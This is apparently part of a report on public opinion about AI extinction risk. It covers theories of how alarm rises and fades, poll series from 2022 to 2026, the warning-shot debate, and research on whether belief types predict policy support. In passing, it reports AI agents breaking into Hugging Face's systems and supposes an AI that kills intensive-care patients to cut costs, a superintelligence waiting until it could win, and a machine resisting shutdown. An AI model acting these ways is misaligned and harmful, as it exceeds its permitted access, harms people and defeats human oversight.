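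Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on the speed of progress. They reject a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable before people can adapt. In a passage quoted on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they draw a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have planned for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. So they think preparation for superintelligence can wait until people know more about it. If progress is faster than they expect, there may not be time to prepare. Resilience also helps only with harms that people can recover from, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, and not with extinction.

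*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues against inferring from gradual effects that AI is a normal technology. The effects could begin gradually and then accelerate. The paper still accepts that the policy conclusions of the view it criticises may be correct. If AI is abnormal, it is even more important that defences keep up with attackers.

### The time that preparation takes

Waiting to worry until there is something to worry about, as the shopkeeper might suggest, works only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose a country needs six years to agree on safety rules, train inspectors and start enforcement, but the first unmistakable sign of danger comes four years before the danger itself. A country that waits for the sign will be unprotected for two years. These numbers are invented, but real rule-making can also be slow. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a stalled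 AI bill in Britain and delays to key provisions of the European Union's AI Act.

Early preparation can also be wasted. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is a good argument against writing detailed rules for a machine that nobody has designed, but a weaker one against training inspectors or studying how to control AI, because that work would be useful for many different systems.

### Small chances of large losses

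Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, so some researchers must have given much higher figures. Someone who accepts the median can fairly say that disaster will probably not happen, but that alone doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

It can be a mistake to ignore a danger because it is unlikely. If a shopkeeper has a one in 500 chance of a fire each year and a fire would cost him $200,000, his expected loss is $400 a year. He would probably pay more than that for insurance, because a fire would ruin him. *Big bang, low bar* objects to a similar mistake in public debate, where commentators dismiss long-term dangers from AI because there are plenty of short-term ones, although people could care about both.

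He needs to worry about a disaster only if he has some evidence that the danger is real and that a precaution would reduce it, just as he would want to know that an insurer would pay before he bought a policy.

### Who decides when few people pay attention

When the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests have more influence over the outcome. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives this as its main reason for mobilising the public. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, AI companies and their allies have had over 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain and outnumbered other voices by 8.7 to 1. The post also cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions in which average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on what the government did.

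People who support rules but never think about them may therefore get none. According to the post, an organised public can overcome this disadvantage once an issue starts to decide elections. But it also mentions American gun control, where sustained public pressure has not produced the federal law that campaigners wanted.

This should matter to Diane. If AI really is for "those people up there", that is partly because so many others leave it to them. But taking an interest herself would change very little unless many others did too.

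### Limited attention, other dangers and false alarms

The shopkeeper can reply that his time is limited. Spending an evening on his accounts might save his shop, while reading about superintelligence would do almost nothing to make humanity safer. Societies also divide up the work of managing risks. Most people know little about aircraft maintenance and rely on engineers and inspectors, which is sensible as long as the inspectors exist and have the power to ground a plane. He might reasonably support an AI regulator, vote accordingly and give the matter no more thought.

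He can also point to other dangers. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that concern about one AI risk does not necessarily reduce concern about another, but money and working hours are more limited than concern. Experts offer no simple order of priority. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%.

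Another reply is that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. This is a good reason to distrust a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong, but it is weak evidence about extinction in general, because nobody would be alive to count a correct prediction. Checking the forecasters' smaller predictions, such as how AI systems would behave in tests, is more informative.

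## How complacency turns into alarm, in theory and in the polls of 2022 to 2026

The shopkeeper could stop being indifferent without learning anything new about superintelligence. He might hear from a customer, and then from his own sister, that a researcher had resigned from an AI company, and be worried by the weekend. If this happened to millions of people in one month, polls would record a rise in concern but would not show whether people had responded to better evidence or to each other.

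"Alarm" here means any rise in concern, justified or not. "Panic" means alarm that is out of proportion to the evidence and crowds out deliberation. Researchers have proposed several theories of how alarm grows and fades, and each implies different poll results.

### Attention that rises and falls

Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that Americans rarely pay close attention to any domestic problem for long. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, some experts worry about a problem but most people don't notice it. Then a dramatic event makes the public both alarmed and confident that somebody can fix the problem soon. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem, as drivers who dislike smog benefit from their cars. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged,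 some avoid the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. Meanwhile, a newer issue starts to attract attention.

In the last stage, interest returns only now and then. But agencies the government set up during the alarm usually survive, so the problem still gets more attention on average than before the cycle began.

If superintelligence follows this cycle, the share of people who name AI as the country's most important problem should jump after a dramatic event and later fall, even if the danger has not changed. The share who call AI dangerous when asked need not fall, because people can keep an opinion they no longer think about. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints part of the article, describes a similar pattern in Gallup's surveys about the most important problem, where economic conditions are a constant concern while most other issues come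 and go.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, those where a minority suffers much more than everyone else, the cause benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting in itself. Job losses in a few occupations would fit these conditions fairly well. Extinction would not meet the first condition because it would affect everyone, and AI agents that escape from their makers do not meet the third because they are exciting news.

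*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that government organisations were most active at the peak of public concern or just after it, which suggests that campaigners have limited time to get a response. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review other studies that tested the cycle. Critics say Downs proposed too many stages and overlooked ways attention can last, such as links between issues. For example, someone who starts reading about AI because her electricity bill has gone up may keep reading when the news turns to superintelligence.

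### Small accidents and large reactions

Events that do little physical damage can still cause great public concern. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares the process to a stereo receiver, which can turn a signal up or down. News of an event passes through scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends, who each emphasise some parts and drop others. Repetition and drama tend to increase concern. So do arguments between experts, because they suggest that nobody really understands the danger.

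People also react to what an event seems to reveal about the future, which the paper calls its "signal value". A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider concern because people understand trains, while a minor accident at a nuclear reactor may cause a great deal because people take it as a sign of worse accidents to come. The radiation from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, but governments tightened regulation and public opposition to nuclear power grew. Operators around the world also shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

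Society can also dampen concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking and indoor radon as serious hazards that drew relatively little public interest.

Polls should therefore show concern rising after an unfamiliar kind of accident, even if nobody was hurt, and spreading to other uses of the same technology. When officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may also conclude that managers are hiding risks, so such resignations should reduce trust in AI companies as well as increase fear of AI.

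*Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, a later analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that these social processes substantially shape a hazard's economic and social effects. However, the amount of amplification varied systematically with characteristics of the risks and events, so public reactions were not arbitrary.

Kasperson and colleagues count lost trust and stricter regulation among an accident's consequences, along with deaths and injuries. They reject the idea that there is a "true" risk which the public distorts. Anyone who accepts this will find it hard to call a public reaction excessive.

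### Beliefs that spread because they spread

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, are much more willing to say that the public has made a mistake. They start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States in 1996, but news reports about industrial waste are far more common, so people find waste dumps more frightening than deer.

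In an availability cascade, people express a belief in public, which makes it come to mind more easily and seem more plausible, so more people express it. Some adopt the belief because they know little about the subject and assume that others know more. Others only pretend to hold it, to avoid seeming stupid or callous. Listeners can't tell that they are pretending, and may become genuinely worried.

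Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would be dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each independent, informed warning should double those odds. Five customers warn him. If he treats their warnings as independent, he doubles the odds five times and gets 32 to 9, a 78% chance. But if all five were repeating one researcher's post, he should have doubled the odds only once and got 2 to 9, an 18% chance.

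Activists, companies and officials can start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein do not think the results are always bad, because cascades can overcome public apathy and start a debate about a neglected problem. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the struggle for black civil rights. True and false warnings can spread in the same way, so the speed and size of a cascade do not show whether the belief is correct.

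If a cascade is under way, concern should rise quickly without much new evidence. It should rise most among people who know least, because those with good information of their own can rely on it instead of following others. If people are only pretending to be worried, they should also sound more alarmed in public than in an anonymous survey.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticise Sunstein's approach to risk for leaving out the role of cultural values. They argue that people dispute a risk partly because regulating it would endorse one vision of society over another. If they are right, alarm about AI should spread easily among people with some worldviews and meet resistance from others.

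### Worries that move on to the next technology

In 1941, the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with this example and argues that people have had similar worries about one technology after another. The public becomes anxious, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they start again. By the time they have made progress, a newer technology has become the main concern.

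Orben defines technology panics as periods when the population is intensely worried about a technology. This definition is broader than the one used here because it includes justified worry.

If concern about AI follows this pattern, it should rise as more people use AI and fade as they get used to it or turn to a newer worry. People with personal experience of a technology should also worry less, and *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that it makes them less likely to believe a technology corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some current concerns about AI could subside, as worries about privacy did after portable cameras became familiar.

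This may well happen with chatbots. But nobody can get used to a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and if somebody built one, it would be the newer technology. Past exaggerated fears about children's entertainment are also poor evidence about a machine that might resist being switched off.

The table shows what each theory would lead a pollster to expect, and a result that would count against it.

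| Theory | What polls should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Salience jumps after a dramatic event, then falls while the problem remains | Salience stays high for years without new events |
| Social amplification (Kasperson and colleagues) | Concern follows what an event seems to reveal about the future, and spreads to related technologies | Concern follows the number of people harmed |
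| Availability cascade (Kuran and Sunstein) | Concern rises quickly without much new evidence, mostly among people who know little | Well-informed people change their minds first, in response to new evidence |
| Technology panics (Orben) | Concern rises as use spreads, then fades with familiarity or a newer technology | Long-term users grow more worried |

### Whether an incident can wake people up

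Many people who fear superintelligence hope for a warning shot, an incident that reveals the danger without causing the full disaster. They disagree about how much one would help.

In a blog post for Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest proposed a broader concept, the "risk awareness moment", after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, "though not inevitable". An AI failure or even a book could cause it, and concern could grow gradually or all at once. Who the relevant people are depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might require only their leaders to be convinced, whereas a national law would require convincing people in government and perhaps voters.

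Guest gave several reasons why governments might still fail to act. Good rules could take too long to introduce, some people might decide the benefits of AI were worth the risk, and rival countries might not trust each other to keep an agreement. Governments could also have little time, because an AI powerful enough to alarm everyone might not be much weaker than one that could cause a catastrophe.

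One campaigner for a pause in AI development considers it callous to hope for a disaster, and she doubts that one would alarm the public. She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it concludes that this would minimise costs and suffering. The first reports blame a power cut at one hospital and a faulty update at another. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on a different explanation, and some people are debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all.

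She thinks an event alarms people only if they already understand what it would mean. ChatGPT was her warning shot because she had thought for years about what it would mean for a computer to hold a conversation. Within months she had left her job to campaign. Someone without that background could have the same conversation and see only a clever toy. Campaigners therefore need to explain the danger before an incident happens, as they would have to even if none ever did.

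People can also draw opposite conclusions from a near miss. Nuclear war seemed close several times during the Cold War. One person may conclude from this that the world was lucky, and another that the danger was exaggerated. So nobody can know in advance whether an incident will serve as a warning.

Some of the campaigner's readers replied that politics does often change in bursts. If so, campaigners should prepare for them, for example by having a bill ready, as well as persuading people one at a time.

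Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a clear alarm may never come. They expect a superintelligence to wait to act until it could win, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to create a bioweapon, for instance, AI companies could reply that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. COVID-19 didn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists still debated whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

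*The Lemoine Effect* argues that early warnings can make later ones less effective. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. In its account, the most easily alarmed person raises a concern too early, and everyone else correctly dismisses it. They then keep dismissing it out of habit, even when the technology has improved enough to justify the concern.

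Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the campaigner on the need for preparation. They accept that a shock can change policy if people in power are ready to use it. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a reason to do so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians who already feared superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

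The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 is a good example of an alarm people were prepared for. The satellite did little more than send out radio beeps, but Americans already feared a Soviet nuclear attack, and a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. In the terms of Kasperson and colleagues, the launch had extremely high signal value. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and passed a law to fund education in science and languages. Supporters had wanted federal money for schools for years, and Sputnik gave them a new argument.

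The alarm also contributed to politicians' mistaken warnings of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States responded to Sputnik mainly by trying to go faster, and an AI incident could prompt the same response if people saw it as proof that a rival country was ahead. Sputnik therefore shows that alarm can lead to rapid political action, but not that it will lead to restraint.

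### The same question, asked repeatedly

Pollsters ask such different questions about AI that changes in opinion are easiest to see when one pollster repeats a question. Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows Pew's results, the main events, and a newer Reuters/Ipsos series on whether AI is having a negative impact on society.

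| Date | Event | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | | Pew: 38% more concerned |
| May 2023 | The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to warn about AI; researchers and company heads sign a statement on extinction | |
| August 2023 | | Pew: 52% more concerned |
| August 2024 | | Pew: 51% more concerned |
| June 2025 | | Pew: 50% more concerned |
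| February–March 2026 | Opinion turns against data centres | |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | |
| August 2026 | | Reuters/Ipsos: 36% negative impact |
| September 2026 | Resignation at Anthropic; AI companies call for a slowdown | Reuters/Ipsos: 39% negative impact |

The 14-point rise between December 2022 and August 2023 is far too large to be sampling error, because Pew surveyed thousands of people each time. Most of the rise was matched by a fall in the share who were equally concerned and excited, from 46% to 36%. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%. These totals don't show which individuals changed their minds, but they suggest that people who became mainly concerned were more likely to have had mixed feelings about AI before than to have been enthusiastic.

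The cause of the rise is much harder to establish. In those eight months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, Hinton's departure was front-page news, and he and others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two surveys cannot show how much each of these contributed. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so some people may have been thinking of homework and job applications and never have heard of the statement.

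Americans turned against data centres several months before the Hugging Face breach and the September resignation, so neither event could have started that change.

The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series is much less certain. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the September poll, a four-day survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll was equally precise, the margin on the difference between them is

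√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The true change could therefore have been anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. The 39% was the highest figure since the series began in March, but that is weaker evidence of a rise than it sounds. If a pollster asks a question monthly from March to September and opinion never changes, the September figure still has a one in seven chance of being the highest.

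Both readings also came after the Hugging Face breach, so comparing them cannot show how the breach affected opinion at the time. In September, only 11% of respondents thought AI was having a positive impact, and half were not sure or did not answer, even though 69% had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. Uncertainty was therefore still more common than alarm on this question at the height of the publicity.

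Several polls on extinction followed in the autumn, but none repeated an earlier question word for word, so they can't extend either series.

### Why one resignation spread so far

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after only four months there, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning soon had 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Similar warnings from more senior people had drawn far fewer views. A post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million in 48 hours (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

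Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had become more receptive. When Hinton left Google, data centres were not a political issue. Polls on them had shown an even three-way split, but in February and March 2026 they began to show majority opposition. By September, 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. People who were already angry with AI companies may have been quicker to believe that the companies were also risking everyone's lives. If so, concern spread from one issue to a related one, as Kasperson and colleagues would expect.

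He also suggests an availability cascade, which can start when a post becomes popular for almost arbitrary reasons, such as who happened to share it first. This may be true, but it is hard to test afterwards, because luck can explain both why one post spread and why a similar one didn't. Lichtenberg also writes of "over 100 million accounts", but the view counts exaggerate how many people were involved, since one person who sees a post five times can add five views.

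Some people who repeated the warning were well informed themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He still worked for the company and had much better information than most people. His view gave anyone who had not already heard it a reason to take the warning more seriously, though his estimate could still be wrong.

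The alarming breach at Hugging Face may also have mattered. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Coxon's resignation followed both events, as well as a change in opinion about data centres, and a senior colleague immediately supported him. One case isn't enough to tell which of these made the difference.

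A survey that happened to be under way on 8 September would be more informative. Researchers could compare people interviewed on the 7th with those interviewed on the 9th, since opinion about data centres would hardly have changed in two days. Even this could not separate Coxon's influence from Hubinger's, because they spoke out at almost the same time.

These events partly support each side in the argument over warning shots. The strongest reaction followed a resignation rather than the breach, which supports Guest's decision not to assume that the trigger would be something an AI did. People had also heard similar warnings for more than three years, yet the latest one spread furthest, contrary to what the Lemoine effect would suggest. Politicians from both parties expressed alarm. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who strongly favours beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous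 and frightening", while the Democratic senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first".

But Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that attention does not necessarily lead to action. When the Reuters/Ipsos poll appeared, the federal government had done little, President Trump still favoured rapid development, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

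### Whether Americans panicked

The CBS News poll with YouGov is a good test of whether people were too alarmed to deliberate, because it came just over a week after the resignation. Most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it, given competition with China and the hope of medical discoveries. People too alarmed to deliberate would be unlikely to weigh the drawbacks of a ban in this way.

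The questions may have helped respondents, since a person asked about China and medicine will probably think about both. Their answers are also hard to reconcile. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. They may have thought it through and wanted both countries to slow down, or they may not have thought about how the two aims fit together. When people had to choose in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

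Opinion polls cannot settle the other part of the definition, whether alarm was out of proportion to the evidence, because that depends on how dangerous AI really is. If Hubinger is right that there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will die, wanting to slow down is a mild response. If the risk is close to zero, slowing down would delay useful discoveries for very little benefit.

Both polls were conducted online, without an interviewer to impress, so much of the concern was probably sincere. In the CBS poll, opinions did not closely follow age or party, which suggests that AI had not yet become a cultural dispute of the kind Kahan and colleagues describe. But party is only a rough guide to worldview, and in October Democrats were clearly more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways,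 so some of the demand for a slowdown may have had more to do with work than with superintelligence.

"Panic" may describe some AI companies better than it describes the public. Axios reported that AI companies were "in full panic" because they feared losing control of the politics before the November election.

The most costly public response so far has been to data centres. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Some of this could be an overreaction. If a town blocks a data centre because residents expect it to double their electricity bills, when it would have raised them by only 1%, the town has given up jobs and tax revenue for very little. But whether a town has overreacted depends on evidence about electricity, noise and water, and the 2026 warnings about extinction have little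 bearing on that. Blocking one data centre would also do little to prevent superintelligence if the company built it in the next county.

A response can be harmful even if the fear behind it is reasonable, as the extra reactor restarts after Three Mile Island show. Something similar could happen with AI if the public punished companies more for reporting accidents than for hiding them. Companies would then report fewer accidents, and everyone else would know less about the danger. Kuran and Sunstein recommend giving the public easy access to scientific information about risks, so that people rely less on what others appear to believe. For AI, this would work only if companies were willing to share what they know.

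### Whether attention is fading

Pew's series shows no sign that concern faded after 2023. Concern changed by only 2 points over the next two years, although people had time to get used to chatbots. This is some evidence against the idea that alarm about AI is just another technology panic. But AI also became more capable and more widely used in those years, so familiarity may have reduced some worries while new developments added others.

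The issue-attention cycle describes attention, which Pew's question does not measure. Interest in AI could have risen and fallen several times between 2023 and 2025 without changing the share of people who said they were concerned. Sharma got 1 million views in February 2026 and Coxon got 142 million in September, which suggests that attention can rise very quickly, and it could fall just as fast.

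Alarm about superintelligence is likely to fade because most people's own experience of AI does not remind them of it. Axios describes a typical manager who uses AI to search for information and write emails, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and doesn't understand the excitement. But monthly electricity bills may keep AI in the news even when nobody is talking about extinction.

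The September polls came too early to show any decline, but pollsters could use them as a baseline. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed news about a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good. If a later poll finds that far fewer people are following such news but about as many favour a slowdown, attention will have faded while opinion stayed the same.

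## Whether a person's type predicts policy support and behaviour

Campaigners and politicians sort people into types to predict what they will support and do. If knowing that the electrician holds the threat view doesn't help predict whether he would back a ban, sign a petition or change his vote, the label only summarises his survey answers.

### A fair test

A fair test of whether a person's type predicts their policy support or behaviour must use outcomes that were not among the questions that defined the types. It must also check whether knowing the type improves on predictions based on simpler information, such as the person's age, party and general level of concern about AI.

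To test whether a person's type predicts an outcome, researchers have to define the types without using that outcome. Suppose 1,000 people say whether they worry about AI and whether they want the government to regulate it. Half say yes to each question, and worried people are no more likely than anyone else to want regulation. A researcher calls the 250 people who said yes twice "alarmed", the 250 who said no twice "relaxed" and the other 500 "mixed". She will find that all of the alarmed and none of the relaxed want regulation, but only because she used their answers about regulation to define the types.

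Real segmentations are less extreme because they use more questions, but some have a milder form of the same problem. The four American classes based on Pew's questions, including Extreme Alarm, were partly defined by a question on regulation, so they were bound to differ somewhat on regulation. YouGov formed its optimists and abstainers using data on whether people use AI, so it cannot count a difference in AI use between them as a successful prediction.

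Types must also predict better than simpler information does, which is harder. Suppose 60% of threat types and 20% of indifferent types want to ban superintelligence. Most threat types would probably rate their concern about AI at 4 or 5 out of 5, and most indifferent types at 1 or 2, so a pollster could predict support for a ban from that rating alone. To find out whether the types add anything, she has to compare them among people who gave the same rating. Among people who chose 3, knowing the type adds nothing if 40% of both types want a ban, but it improves the prediction if 55% of threat types and 25% of indifferent types do. She should also compare the types among people of the same age and party.

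If types mostly divide people by how worried they are, knowing a person's type is unlikely to predict their policy support and behaviour much better than a rating of their worry, because the rating already contains nearly all the same information.

### Beliefs about workers and wages

The most direct evidence on types and policy is about jobs rather than superintelligence. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues, uses a YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians from November 2023. Respondents said what they thought AI would do to wages, hiring, prices and product quality, and whether it would help workers or replace them. The researchers then used latent class analysis to sort respondents into four "belief types".

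*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes Complementers, who think AI will enhance what people can do, and Substituters, who think it will replace them. Skeptics doubt that AI will have the promised effects, and Uncertains don't know what to expect. Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. Complementers favoured policies that help workers adapt. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, which summarises Magistro's next project, gives retraining programmes and wage insurance as examples of such policies. Magistro reports that the types also predicted how people voted.

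These types meet the first requirement, since the researchers defined them by beliefs about the economy and then looked at policy support and votes. But those beliefs are still fairly close to the policy views they predict, because someone who expects AI to replace workers has an obvious reason to want to delay it.

The result on immigration is more surprising, because restricting immigration would not stop a machine from taking someone's job. One explanation is that Substituters want to protect workers from every kind of competition. Another is that some people believe one side's economic gain is another's loss, which leads them both to expect replacement and to oppose immigration. If so, this outlook would explain their policy views better than their belief about AI does, and a few questions about trade and immigration might predict their views on automation taxes just as accurately as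 that belief.

Party affiliation is another possible explanation. Borwein and colleagues found that the types divide voters along existing party lines. A type associated with a party will predict votes even if nobody votes on the basis of AI. The types would pass the second requirement if Substituters and Complementers with the same party and level of concern still wanted different policies.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and others that showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Since watching a video cannot change someone's upbringing or party, at least part of the link between beliefs about AI and policy preferences is probably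 causal.

The four types match the three views only loosely. A Substituter expects AI to threaten jobs, but may never have considered whether it could threaten human survival. A Complementer expects a good tool, but not necessarily a companion. Skeptics and Uncertains are the most likely to hold the indifference view, but even descriptions of the same research leave the boundary between them unclear. Magistro's Skeptics doubt AI's promised effects, whereas the Russell Sage Foundation describes them as people who "lack decisive views". Someone who has decided that AI is overrated could respond very differently to a new policy than someone who is undecided.

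Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, cautions that the survey covers a single point in time and that experience with AI could soften some fears and confirm others. The survey also predates the warnings of September 2026 by nearly three years.

### Politicians and their constituents

*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares the policy preferences of groups with different beliefs about AI, using parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. Latent class analysis again separated people who expected technology to help workers from people who expected it to replace workers.

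Politicians most often thought that technology would complement workers, and they favoured long-term responses. Citizens were more likely to expect it to replace workers, and they wanted protection against short-term harm. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences between the two groups. Politicians probably differ from their voters in traits such as age and education, which could have produced a gap even if holding office had no effect.

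The pattern fits the idea that beliefs influence which policies people support, but politicians' work could also explain why they differ from voters. A councillor who has sat through years of budget meetings may prefer long-term programmes whatever she thinks of AI. The most informative comparison is therefore among politicians, who share the same job. Those in communities where automation had already had a large effect were more skeptical that technology would bring economic benefits. Their job cannot explain this difference, but their communities may also be poorer or more dependent on one industry, which could.

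The study suggests that knowing how many people belong to each type is not enough to forecast policy. Most people in a town could want protection from job losses, and their council could still plan for retraining.

### Perceived risk and trust

Most other research starts with individual beliefs rather than types of people. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that also asked whether AI was likely to cause human extinction. They distinguished softer policies, such as slowing AI development, from stronger ones, such as banning advanced systems.

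People who saw more risk in AI and people who trusted the government were more likely to support both kinds of measure. People who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to support restrictions.

Trust could explain why people who share the threat view want different policies. Suppose the electrician and his brother both think superintelligence would be a disaster. The electrician trusts the government to enforce a ban fairly, but his brother expects it to exempt its own laboratories. A typology based only on the danger they expect would put them in the same group and predict that they support the same policy.

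The researchers describe perceived risk and trust in government as significant predictors, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the links, but they may still be weak. In a sample of 1,099, a simple correlation of 0.06 is statistically significant but accounts for less than half a percent of the variation.

In a larger survey, trust in the government made no clear difference to support for regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* covers 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, surveyed in December 2025. People who considered AI risky agreed more strongly that it needs regulation, as did people who knew more about AI and those who were older, better educated or better paid. Political ideology and trust in technology firms made no clear difference either.

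The two studies may disagree because they asked about different things. Even someone who distrusts the government may agree that AI "requires regulation", since agreeing commits them to very little. Supporting a ban requires more confidence in whoever would enforce it. The results may also differ because the studies were done in different countries and years.

The seven-country study also included a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent saw pairs of proposed rules with randomly varied features and chose one from each pair. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, put governments or technology firms in charge, and be national or international. Because the features varied at random, a difference in how often people chose proposals with a given feature shows how much that feature itself mattered to them.

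People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% to 44%). The gaps for the proposals' other two features were about a quarter as large. People preferred safety in all seven countries, though the result in China could be due to chance. The preference was weaker among people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. This resembles the Canadian gap between politicians and citizens, since people in such jobs are more likely to influence policy.

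A 12-point gap allows for considerable disagreement. But left–right ideology did not affect which rules people preferred, so the study gives little evidence that left and right form opposing camps on AI.

Expecting benefits from AI appears to be a poor predictor of whether someone supports regulating it. In their 2021 survey, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that perceived benefits influenced people's support for using AI but not their support for governing it. Knowing that the nurse looks forward to working with AI would therefore help predict whether she wants her hospital to adopt it, but not whether she wants the government to inspect it first.

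### What a German network adds

Perceptions of AI depend on one another, so it is hard to tell which of them matters for policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) approaches this problem with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows connect variables that depend on each other. It uses telephone interviews from June 2023 with 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over.

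Suppose interest in AI leads people to search for information, and searching leads them to hear about European rules. The network would have an arrow from interest to searching and another from searching to hearing about the rules, but none directly from interest to hearing. Once a researcher knows whether someone has searched, that person's interest provides no further information about whether she has heard of the rules. The probability of any full set of answers is then a product:

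P(interest, search, heard) = P(interest) × P(search | interest) × P(heard | search)

The researchers used a computer to find the arrows that best fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity. They repeated this on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see which arrows kept appearing. They ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any that would make a person's age depend on her opinions. The resulting arrows show which answers help to predict others, but they don't prove that one causes another.

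The researchers also calculated how much each variable contributes to the variation in an outcome, using the Sobol index:

S = variance of the group averages ÷ total variance

Suppose half the public thinks existing rules are too weak, and 95% of them want legal requirements for AI. The other half thinks the rules are adequate, and 75% of them want legal requirements. Overall support is 85%, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall figure, so the variance of the group averages is 0.01. Dividing 0.01 by 0.1275 gives an index of about 0.08, which means that a 20-point difference, though it looks large, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in support.

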